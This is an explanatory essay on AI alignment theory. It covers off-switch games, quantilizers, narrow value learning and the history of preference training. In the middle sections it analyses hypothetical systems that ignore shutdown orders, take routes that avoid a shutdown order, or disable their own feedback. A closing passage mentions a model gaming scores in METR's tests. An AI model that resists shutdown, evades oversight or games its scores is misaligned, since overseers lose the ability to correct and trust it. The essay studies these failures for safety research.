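Suppose the commuter's assistant could sell her bicycle. The sale is worth 10 points to her if she dislikes cycling and −10 if she likes it, and the assistant assigns equal probability to each. Selling without asking is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. Asking her first is worth 5 on average, because the assistant then sells the bicycle only if she wants it sold.

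The advantage disappears if the switch carries no information about U. If lightning might hit the switch while the robot waits, waiting yields a mixture of U and 0, which can't be better than the larger of the two. The person's mistakes matter because they also make the switch less informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

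For a robot whose beliefs about U are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, π′(U) is how steeply this probability rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The other term adds to the value of waiting when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend closely on the plan's value.

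Later work relaxes these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the person send messages about her preferences, and it models several forms of limited rationality. It too finds that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

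### The average is one fixed function

Shah objects that uncertainty does not change what the system does in the end. His post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* imagines a system that has already updated on all possible information about the utility function. It may still consider several utility functions possible, but to choose a policy it averages over them. Because expected values add up, this is the same as maximizing the single function

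Ū(h) = Σ P(U | data) · U(h),

where the sum runs over all candidate utility functions U. With no more evidence to come, the weights never change, so Ū is as fixed as a function that a designer wrote by hand. If the candidates or the weights are wrong, Ū is wrong, and the system maximizes it anyway. Shah adds that most researchers don't regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem and value it for other reasons.

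Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it well known that an agent can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average, but they point out that this assumes the agent can't learn anything more about its reward. The assumption fails when the agent has an off switch, because a person who presses it provides new evidence. Their answer works for a system that is still learning, but Shah's objection is about what the system has learned by the end.

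A system can also remain uncertain forever without any reason to defer. Suppose it gives equal weight to the explanations that the cake eater loves cake and that he perversely eats what he hates. The average of the two reward functions is then the same for eating and skipping. Asking him doesn't help, because if he says yes to more cake, then more cake is good for him under one explanation and equally bad under the other. The off-switch result assumes that people tend to approve of what is good for them, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behavior.

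### When the system is confident and wrong

The commuter's assistant may become so confident about what she wants that it stops asking her. After she takes the bus on three mornings because her bicycle is at the repair shop, it is wrongly 98 percent sure that she dislikes cycling. It then values selling the bicycle at 9.6 points and asking first at 9.8, if it trusts her answer. But if it thinks she answers such questions wrongly 5 percent of the time, asking is worth only 9.3, so it sells the bicycle without asking. If she had objected, the assistant would have thought her objection more than twice as likely to be a mistake as to be real.

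In this example, the assistant asks only while the chance that it is wrong exceeds her error rate. People may seldom answer important questions wrongly, and under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, her error rate for a decision this large would be about 1 in 22,000. Even at that rate, the assistant would sell without asking after eight mornings, because its confidence grows exponentially with the number of mornings.

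In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect. A system is corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from work by Soares and colleagues. Carey's system chooses between a plan worth 2 − 52θ points and a safe alternative worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One system in ten contains a sign error and values the plan at 2 + 52θ.

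| | True value of the plan | Value according to the faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty system is uncertain about θ and treats the person's instructions as evidence about it. But both candidate utilities rank the plan above the alternative and above being switched off, so no instruction can change the system's choice. The combination of a faulty system and θ = 1 occurs 5 percent of the time and loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be −0.6.

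Carey then forces the system to obey a shutdown order. The person can now recommend the safe alternative and shut the system down if it starts the plan anyway, which earns 0.9 points on average. This fails if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the order, because it takes that route and the expected loss returns. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system shut itself down. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but not if avoiding the switch slightly increases it, for example because the switch contains useful parts.

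These results are consistent with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey argues that designers want an off switch precisely for cases where such assumptions have failed. He would rather have a small module that programmers can verify and that works even if the prior or reward function contains serious errors.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) makes a similar point about systems that become "confidently wrong". If a value learner concluded that people ultimately care only about feeling pleasure, it might have a strong incentive to gather resources and put as many people as possible on opiates. It would lose its earlier caution because it would no longer expect to learn anything from people.

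### Broad priors and continued feedback

Defenders of assistance games can reply that designers should give the system a broad prior and never stop giving it feedback. *The Off-Switch Game* supports both recommendations, because a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to wait, and every decision about the switch gives it more evidence. A system that keeps asking could also correct mistakes the designers didn't foresee. But this reply depends heavily on the quality of the prior and the feedback.

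The true utility function must be among the candidates, and even a large prior probability for it may not be enough. Suppose the system's mistake model makes each observation twice as likely under some wrong utility function as under the right one. Twenty observations would then outweigh a prior that favors the right function by a million to one. More feedback helps only if the system interprets it well enough for the true function to become more probable relative to the wrong ones. Carey notes that the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all the possibilities is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations that are also free of serious errors.

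A system could instead test its model of the person before relying on it. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the system follows orders for a fixed period while predicting each one. It acts on its own judgment afterwards only if its predictions were accurate. Carey imagines a system that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test, and takes the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the system will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

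Some feedback is also less informative than it looks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a person whose action is best for both her actual goal and another goal. For example, a guest who takes tea may want tea in particular, or she may be equally happy with tea, coffee or cocoa. If the two were equally likely beforehand and she never makes mistakes, her choice raises the probability that she wants tea in particular to only three quarters. The paper proves that one such observation can't make the system certain of her goal, however reliable she is. Feedback is more informative in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions, but a system can't seek out such situations for a goal missing from its list.

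A very broad prior also makes the system less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions available. They warn that in their game the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If a robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

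*The Oversight Game* (2025) obtains deference without relying on uncertainty. Its AI agent chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight, and the off-switch game is a special case of this setup. The agent's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned for each option. It need not stop asking once it is certain, but its deference depends on having learned those rewards correctly.

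### How a quantilizer limits the damage

A system can optimize less hard without representing uncertainty about its utility function. Designers could ask it only for an outcome that is good enough, which is called satisficing. Taylor and colleagues describe a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the target.

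Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer instead. Designers choose a trusted base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it tends to pick the highest-utility action that the distribution gives any probability. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites quantilizers as a way for a system to be capable without necessarily overoptimizing.

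The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer draws. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action below the cutoff has Q(a) = 0. For an action above it, the quantilizer scales up the base probability to D(a)/q, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. An action that straddles the cutoff gets what is left. So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative and that the utility function leaves out. Then

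Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times as high. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is.

In the earlier example, one option in a million is worth −1,000 points but outscores all ordinary options. These options lower the average value under the base distribution by 0.001 points, so a 0.01-quantilizer loses at most 0.1 points to them on average. The ordinary options in the top 1 percent are worth about 1.9 points, so the quantilizer still averages about 1.8. A maximizer searching ten million options would almost certainly pick one worth −1,000.

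Keeping the best of 100 random options satisfies the same bound, because a given option has at most 100 chances to appear. Taylor proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy that multiplies no base probability by more than 1/q. *when to use quantilization* points out that adding a bonus for human-like actions to the utility function gives no comparable protection, because a system that maximizes the sum still tends to settle on a single action, and nothing limits the hidden harm of that action.

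### What the guarantee costs

The limit on Q(a) applies to good actions too. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer carries it out at most once in 10,000. It does about as well as a person who picks the best of a hundred ideas, which is useful but far from what supporters of ambitious value learning hoped for. Lowering q makes rare plans more likely, whether they are good or harmful.

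*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a text generator with three possible outputs to show how much depends on q. The rare output has the highest score but the lowest quality.

| Output | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximizer always produces C, with a quality of 0.4, while the unoptimized generator averages 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would mostly produce A and average 0.88. With q = 0.1 it would average 0.80, and with q = 0.02 or less it would always produce C, like the maximizer. The best q depends on how common the bad high-scoring outputs are, which the designers usually don't know.

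*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer has the best performance guarantee. If the hidden part of the true reward can only lower the reward, and does so by at most k on average in human demonstrations, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. For a suitable q, no other strategy guarantees more. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. For example, most of a laboratory's value may come from the rare researcher who abandons an assigned task and discovers something important. A quantilizer that ranks actions by progress on the assigned task may never do this.

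Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations with misleading rewards. In one, designers wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning earned high rewards in all three simulations but performed badly by the true measure. Quantilizers did better by that measure. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball. Pinball was the only simulation where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes exact access to the base distribution, whereas Carey's quantilizers had to learn it from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings.

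### Unsafe base distributions and repeated choices

The bound depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one ordinary action in 1,000 causes a disaster, up to 10 percent of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices may cause one. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main difficulty. The designers need a distribution from which a random action is safe but whose top 1 percent is likely to solve the task. For an easy task, records of human behavior may provide one. For a task that no one has managed, almost every action in those records will fail, and the few that score well may be rare because people have good reason to avoid them.

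If the utility function overrates a common output, even mild selection for high scores can do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a numerical example with five outputs, where the largest error is on an output that the system already produces often. The true reward falls as soon as selection begins, and even a limited adjustment toward higher scores reduces it from 0.31 to about 0.04.

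A quantilizer might also pass its task to a maximizer, as a satisficer could. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the base distribution can prevent this if it gives such delegation a very low probability. This protection weakens as it becomes common for people to hand work to powerful optimizers.

Repeated choices create another problem, which MIRI also mentions. Suppose an ordinary action causes a disaster once in a million times. A person who takes 10,000 such actions has a 1 percent chance of causing at least one disaster, but for a 0.01-quantilizer the chance can be as high as 63 percent. Even then, the expected number of disasters is only 100 times the person's, as the bound allows.

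The bound fails if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a trader makes a very large sale on 1 percent of occasions, and ten such sales in a row would crash the market. If the trader's decisions are independent, ten in a row happen once in 10²⁰ attempts. A quantilizer that draws each decision separately with q = 0.01, and whose utility function ranks large sales highest, makes all ten every time. To limit the increase in risk over the whole sequence to a factor of 100, the designers would have to set q at about 0.63 for each decision, which is close to imitating the trader. Having the system draw one complete plan from the top 1 percent would restore the bound, but the designers would need a base distribution over whole plans that they trust, and that single draw would have to cover everything the system does.

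### Neither repair supplies a mistake model

A system that is uncertain about the utility function will ask before it sells the bicycle, which helps when its errors come from a lack of evidence. Quantilizing addresses the way optimization selects for errors. It limits how often the system can choose a rare and badly overrated action, even if the system cannot detect that the action is overrated. Designers could combine the two by having a quantilizer rank actions by the averaged utility function Ū.

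Suppose the robot that wrongly inferred a liking for lava used both utility uncertainty and quantilization. If it has become confident in that inference, it has no reason to ask the walker what she prefers. The quantilizer draws from the 1 percent of human routes that cross the most lava. The damage is limited because a person might have taken any of those routes, but the robot still picks them because it has the walker's preferences backwards. Asking more questions or choosing less extreme routes won't correct this unless the robot also has a better account of why she walked where she did.

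## The turn to narrow value learning

Another response to the case against ambitious value learning is to build a system that learns to do particular tasks the way people want them done, and leaves people to answer the larger questions about their values. Researchers call this narrow value learning, but they have defined it in two ways.

Christiano's 2015 definition of narrow value learning is that the system learns which subgoals a person is pursuing and what she values instrumentally, as a means to something else. It doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones that might serve her long-term values better, although it may correct what she would recognize as errors. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) instead defines it by the system's behavior, which is what people want in a limited domain but isn't expected to stay good in new circumstances. Neither definition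 requires the system to learn anything about morality. In a later talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah counts a robot that reliably cleans a room as value learning and suggests that "specification learning" might be a better name.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book her a dentist's appointment on Tuesday. A narrow learner in Christiano's sense has learned that she wants to go on Tuesday, dislikes moving meetings, and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. It looks for a time that suits her and asks her if the only one clashes with a meeting. A narrow learner in Shah's sense might do the same without representing any of these goals, because it has copied how she books appointments. An ambitious value learner treats her request as just more evidence about her utility function. It might book the appointment, or it might conclude that she would be better off without her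 job, which fills her week with meetings, and arrange for her to leave it instead. She may be grateful later if the learned utility function is right, but nothing in the learner's design makes it keep to her request if the function is wrong.

A commenter noted that copying a person's actions counts as narrow value learning under Shah's definition but not under Christiano's. Shah replied that he had changed the definition on purpose and that both definitions refer to the same thing, since a system could hardly imitate someone well throughout a domain without learning her instrumental goals, at least implicitly. The difference can still affect what a system with limited abilities does. Suppose a person makes half her appointments by email and half by phone, and her AI assistant can write emails but can't hold phone conversations. An assistant that only imitates her would try to phone half the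 time and botch the calls, while one that has inferred that either method gets her what she wants would always send an email.

According to the four-step argument for ambitious value learning, a superintelligent system has to be an expected-utility maximizer, so narrow learning would not be an option for it. Shah answers that the theorems behind this step can't be used to predict how such a system will behave, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. The cake eater's habit maximizes R_π, and a creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Shah concludes that if advanced AI pursues long-term goals, it will be because people built it to, and they could try to build something else. Grace (2021) gives the main reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees that coherence rules out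 no behavior, but argues that it can still make some behavior more likely. If the twitching creature has conflicting preferences, it has a reason to resolve them, even though an observer could describe its twitching as coherent. She compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably leave once the couple settle their argument. Grace thinks that systems which resolve such conflicts waste less effort and so tend to become more goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

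### Which failures narrow learning avoids

To maximize a utility function over all possible futures, a system must assign values to situations that nobody has experienced. Shah doubts that people have formed the values it would need to learn. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he asks what would happen to equal voting rights if people could copy themselves as software. Someone who made millions of copies could decide every election. Most people who believe in equality today haven't thought about this, and a system that extended their principle to such a world might enforce a rule they would give up as soon as they saw the result.

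The booking assistant has to be right about the woman's preferences about dentists and Tuesdays, which she knows and has often shown. It doesn't have to resolve questions about copied voters. In the dinner-for-twenty example, the maximizer did badly because it went far beyond the observer's data. A narrow learner can't make that mistake as long as its options stay within the range of its evidence.

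Narrow value learning still needs a mistake model. Shah stresses in the closing post of *Value Learning* that any system that learns from human feedback has to assume something about how to interpret it. If a user approves a booking, for example, the assistant has to assume that she read it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, her behavior alone can't confirm that assumption. But Christiano thought simple error models were good enough in domains where people act almost rationally. A wrong assumption about bookings also usually leads to nothing worse than a missed appointment.

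A system can also outperform people through narrow learning, which is easier than separating their values from their mistakes. People can often judge behavior they could not have produced. The woman might be unable to find a meeting time for forty colleagues in nine countries, but she can easily tell whether a proposed time suits her. A system trained on such judgments can become better at scheduling than she is. Shah adds that a system can learn tasks that people would rather not perform, such as handling hot objects.

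This works only for behavior that people recognize as good. In his talk, Shah contrasts it with the Go program AlphaGo, which played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have made. AlphaGo could find the move because its reward depended only on winning, so nobody had to approve of the move. Judging an answer can also take far more work than producing it. Suppose a system asked to write an original novel copies passages from five books in a library. A reader may enjoy the result, and she might have to search thousands of books to discover the plagiarism.

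Researchers have proposed ways around both limits. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all use AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Shah describes the aim as a system that can approximate in minutes what a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought. To judge the plagiarized novel, a person would need whatever information the system has about how it produced the text. If these methods work, they would greatly extend people's judgment, but the system would still learn from that judgment and inherit its systematic errors.

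### Continued feedback

Shah argues that a system can produce good outcomes over a long period only if it keeps receiving information about what people want. He compares ambitious value learning to programming a car without sensors to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The programmer would have to work out every steering command in advance by predicting the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, and in practice small errors would add up.

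Suppose the car drifts 10 centimeters to the right every 100 meters. After 600 kilometers without any correction, it would be 600 meters off course. Now suppose that a driver looks up every 100 meters and removes half of the offset. If xₙ is the offset in centimeters after n stretches, then

xₙ₊₁ = ½ · xₙ + 10.

Starting from zero, the offset grows to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and never reaches 20. The driver doesn't need a better model of the road, or even to know why the car drifts. Control theory has theorems that guarantee such systems arrive safely under any disturbance of limited size, whereas a plan fixed in advance typically has some disturbance that would make it fail.

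A utility function that has to cover every possible future can't adjust to changes in what people want, just as the plan without sensors can't adjust to the wind. A narrow learner may need feedback even more than an ambitious one would, because it learns instrumental values, which stop being valuable when circumstances change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety, gave the example of a person who values dollars only for what they can buy. If the currency collapsed, a system that had learned to acquire dollars for her might sell everything else she owns to get more. The concert lover whom a system kept in the ticket queue is a similar case.

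Shah agreed that a narrow learner would not notice such changes by default and that designers would have to work to keep it up to date. He expected most changes to be gradual, so that a system could safely continue for a while with slightly outdated goals and avoid closing off options when it was unsure. Wei Dai doubted that a system could tell which options to keep without knowing what they were ultimately for. He compared the problem to a large multiplication table, which is simple for anyone who understands multiplication but otherwise a long list of unrelated facts.

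The most obvious way to use feedback also brings back the problem with maximization. The system keeps an estimate of the reward function, revises it whenever new feedback arrives, and always takes the action that the current estimate ranks highest. Such a system has an incentive to disable its own feedback, because a later revision would stop it from pursuing its current goal. Even if it leaves the feedback alone, it may start long-term projects that look bad under the revised estimate and are by then hard to stop. Assistance games are meant to use uncertainty to remove the incentive to disable feedback, but this works only while the system remains uncertain about the right things.

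Unlike the driver, people also do not know exactly where they are going. Their feedback may be mistaken, and a system could manipulate it. Shah acknowledged this but was less worried that people would be unable to answer a powerful system's questions. He thought AI tools could help people understand the questions, and that if only very hard ones were left, people would probably have got the simple parts right and avoided extinction.

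Another commenter pointed out that narrowness and feedback are separate choices. A system could keep asking a person about everything she values, or it could learn a few of her instrumental goals once and never ask again. Shah's comparison with the car supports feedback much more than narrowness. A narrow learner without feedback would be safe only while its domain stayed the same.

### How far narrow learning could go

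Christiano doubted that narrow learning would be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and he expected people to want those plans, including ones no human would have thought of. He wrote that it was not clear that anything short of the most ambitious approach could solve the problem researchers ultimately care about. But he thought safety researchers had dismissed narrow learning too quickly.

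One reason is that people have some very general instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A system could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity while its users decided later what to do with the results. It would need a robust concept of human control, but it wouldn't have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict.

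Christiano also thought that a system might help people deliberate about their distant goals even if the system didn't know the answers. Someone thinking about how many people should live in the future will lose track of arguments and make mistakes that she would recognize if somebody pointed them out. A system that understood only her immediate aims could help her avoid these mistakes. Designers could then define a good outcome as one she would judge good after long deliberation of this kind. His last reason is that help with short-term goals can accumulate. If people with good AI assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, the assistants may never need long-term goals of their own.

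All three arguments depend on people doing their part well. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader suggested that human deliberation may be safe only because of the limits people face. Someone might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. He can't do this today, and he may later be glad he couldn't. An assistant that helps people do what they currently want might help him do it. The argument about general goals has another weakness. A system that gathers resources for its users has the kind of goal that critics of maximization fear, and its users are safe only if it understands what it means for them to stay in control.

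In the comments on the same post, Wei Dai asked Shah for the "success story" of narrow value learning, meaning how it was supposed to eventually lead to a good future. Wei Dai had had to guess at this, and thought the sequence should have explained it when it introduced the idea. Shah agreed. He had left it out because his hopes were vaguer than the rest of what he had written.

Shah preferred to describe narrow value learning as a possible algorithm for corrigibility, although even this seemed slightly wrong to him. He imagined a system with a general idea of what people ultimately want, such as staying alive and being happy rather than suffering. It would use that idea to interpret their more immediate goals but could not turn it into a function to maximize. Similarly, a good human assistant knows roughly what her employer wants from life but doesn't try to bring it about without his knowledge.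 Shah also thought the research might be useful even if nobody used its algorithms, because designers of later systems could learn from it which properties to aim for.

Shah's answer gives up some of the simplicity that made narrow learning attractive. Wei Dai had argued that a system could easily learn a list of resources and their worth in familiar circumstances, but that the list would be of little use in new ones. A general concept of resources would be much more useful, but learning it might require knowing what people want the resources for. Shah wanted the system to learn the general concept. It would then have to learn something about people's ultimate values, though a rough account would be enough because the system wouldn't maximize it.

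*What is narrow value learning?* describes domains ranging from narrow ones, such as which food a person likes, to very general ones, such as helping her achieve her life goals. If the domain includes all possible inputs, the system behaves well everywhere, which is what ambitious value learning was supposed to achieve. Shah writes that the most general form of narrow learning amounts to ambitious value learning plus some practical way of producing the behavior it defines. Developers who extend a narrow system to more domains therefore run into more of the difficulties of ambitious value learning, particularly that people's judgment becomes less reliable as situations become less familiar.

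### Competition from less careful maximizers

Even if narrow learners are safe, other systems might outcompete them. A developer whose system pursues long-term goals directly doesn't have to wait for feedback. One reviewer of Shah's argument about coherence doubted that a system could compete if its user had to do a large part of the planning, because planning doesn't divide neatly into a hard part for the machine and an easy part for the person. The reviewer also thought that powerful systems with the right goals might be needed to defend people against powerful systems with the wrong ones.

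Another commenter worried that people might willingly trade away the long-term future. A system with a very long horizon could offer people whatever they wanted until the year 2200 in return for everything afterwards. People often act as though they care little about the distant future, so they might agree even if they would regret it on reflection.

Christiano had answered part of this worry in 2015. A narrow learner can use all its ingenuity to gather resources for its users, and he saw no reason why it should be at a large disadvantage in ordinary competition. Shah hoped that a person and an AI system could pursue goals efficiently together, with the person supplying the goals. But he did not expect that people would, by default, avoid building goal-directed systems. He later wrote that, since writing the sequence, he had come to think deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce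 very capable AI, and that this made goal-directed systems more likely too.

Developers' use of reinforcement learning strengthens the worry. A commenter on Shah's coherence post argued that an environment that grades later outcomes will penalize a system for running around in circles, even if some utility function would justify doing so. Another participant replied that this is a good argument about how people train AI systems, which the coherence theorems do not determine. Both seem right. Shah's argument shows that building maximizers is not mathematically necessary, but commercial pressure and training on measurable outcomes may still lead developers to build them.

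### Did the arguments cause the turn?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues published their method for training agents on human preferences in 2017, more than a year before *Value Learning* began to appear. The dates therefore don't fit a history in which critics showed that ambitious value learning would fail and developers then turned to something more modest.

Most researchers also had no ambitious value learning program to give up. In 2015, Christiano had the impression that practitioners did not see learning a person's complete values as even a long-term goal. In 2019, *What is narrow value learning?* described nearly all work on learning preferences as narrow, including most inverse reinforcement learning. Early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms were designed to match an expert's demonstrations, not exceed them. Any turn to narrow value learning took place among the much smaller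 group who worried about superintelligent systems.

Explaining his motives, Christiano wrote that since 2015 he had believed the simplest plausible way to align AI systems was to have people rate the systems' actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the systems to take highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to write down the human utility function formally. Doubts about ambitious value learning therefore influenced him, but he held them well before the sequence collected them.

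His reasons for the 2017 project were practical. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments would not work, and he could not test more elaborate methods, such as iterated amplification, until someone showed that it did. He considered starting with feedback from a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use people from the start. He wanted to move on to language models quickly and built an early prototype with a colleague's help in 2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

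Developers would probably have adopted RLHF anyway. In reply to a critic of his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that someone was bound to do it sooner or later. He credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Whatever its researchers think of utility functions, a company that sells a chatbot wants it to give answers that customers like.

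Shah has given the clearest account of being persuaded by arguments of this kind. In December 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that he had entered the field 15 or 16 months earlier wanting to infer the correct utility function and optimize it, but had since moved away from this "quite strongly". His research on human biases had made him less optimistic about inferring values from behavior. He also said he would be unhappy with the plan even if the inference worked as well as human judgment, because a function learned from people today would become wrong in unpredictable ways as the world changed. He did not want safety to depend on first answering questions about personal identity, population ethics and changing values.

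Shah wrote the sequence partly to persuade others in the field who, he thought, still held the view he had given up. The person who chose the closing post to be featured on the forum wrote that the sequence had changed their thinking about the whole topic quite a bit. Others told Shah that they found the post on coherence useful, but he later said he did not think the community believed its main point yet. These statements are good evidence that the arguments influenced some safety researchers, but not that the arguments led companies to train chatbots on human preferences.

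### Preference training and written principles

Developers in 2025 and 2026 trained their chatbots partly on people's or AI systems' judgments of answers and partly on written principles. In preference training, each judgment is narrow, because a rater compares two answers to one request and doesn't have to say what a good future would look like. But the domain has become very broad, since people ask the same chatbot about tax returns, symptoms and whether to leave a marriage. By Shah's definition, a chatbot like this is much less narrow than a system that plays Pong, although developers train both in much the same way.

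Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are long public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies use them in training. The companies have gone back to writing down what they want by hand, which value learning was meant to avoid, but they can now write in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret it. This is close to what Barnett expected from GPT-4.

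The Model Spec is mostly narrow in Christiano's sense. OpenAI ranks its own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and ranks those above instructions from users. The model has to work out what businesses and users intend and help them within the limits OpenAI sets. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to pursue that aim directly unless instructed to. An ambitious value learner would instead act on its estimate of what is good for people, whether or not anyone had asked it to.

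The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution goes further toward teaching values. When Claude helps someone, it should consider the person's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it and the unstated standards that an answer should meet. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, for instance, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them, much like Christiano's example of a narrow learner that repairs a bug without causing new problems. But Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own and to use judgment where no rule applies, including in unforeseen situations. That aim is broader than learning people's instrumental goals, though it still doesn't give Claude a utility function to maximize. Because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing, Anthropic also asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, which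 in Shah's terms protects the feedback.

The documents describe what the companies want, but a model may behave differently, so they are better evidence of the companies' aims than of whether narrow learning succeeds. Developers also train models on tasks where a program checks the result, and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model can pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend.

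Some researchers still defend learning human values in full. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences, including those about the distant future. The machines would remain uncertain about these preferences and learn about them from human behavior, so the proposal includes some of the feedback that Shah asks for. Yudkowsky's older idea of coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that this seemed "not bad" as a definition of what people might want, but that it did not seem like something anyone could build. He also thought that inverse reinforcement learning might eventually be able to infer how people want a system to extend their values to new situations, and that this was worth trying at some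 point.
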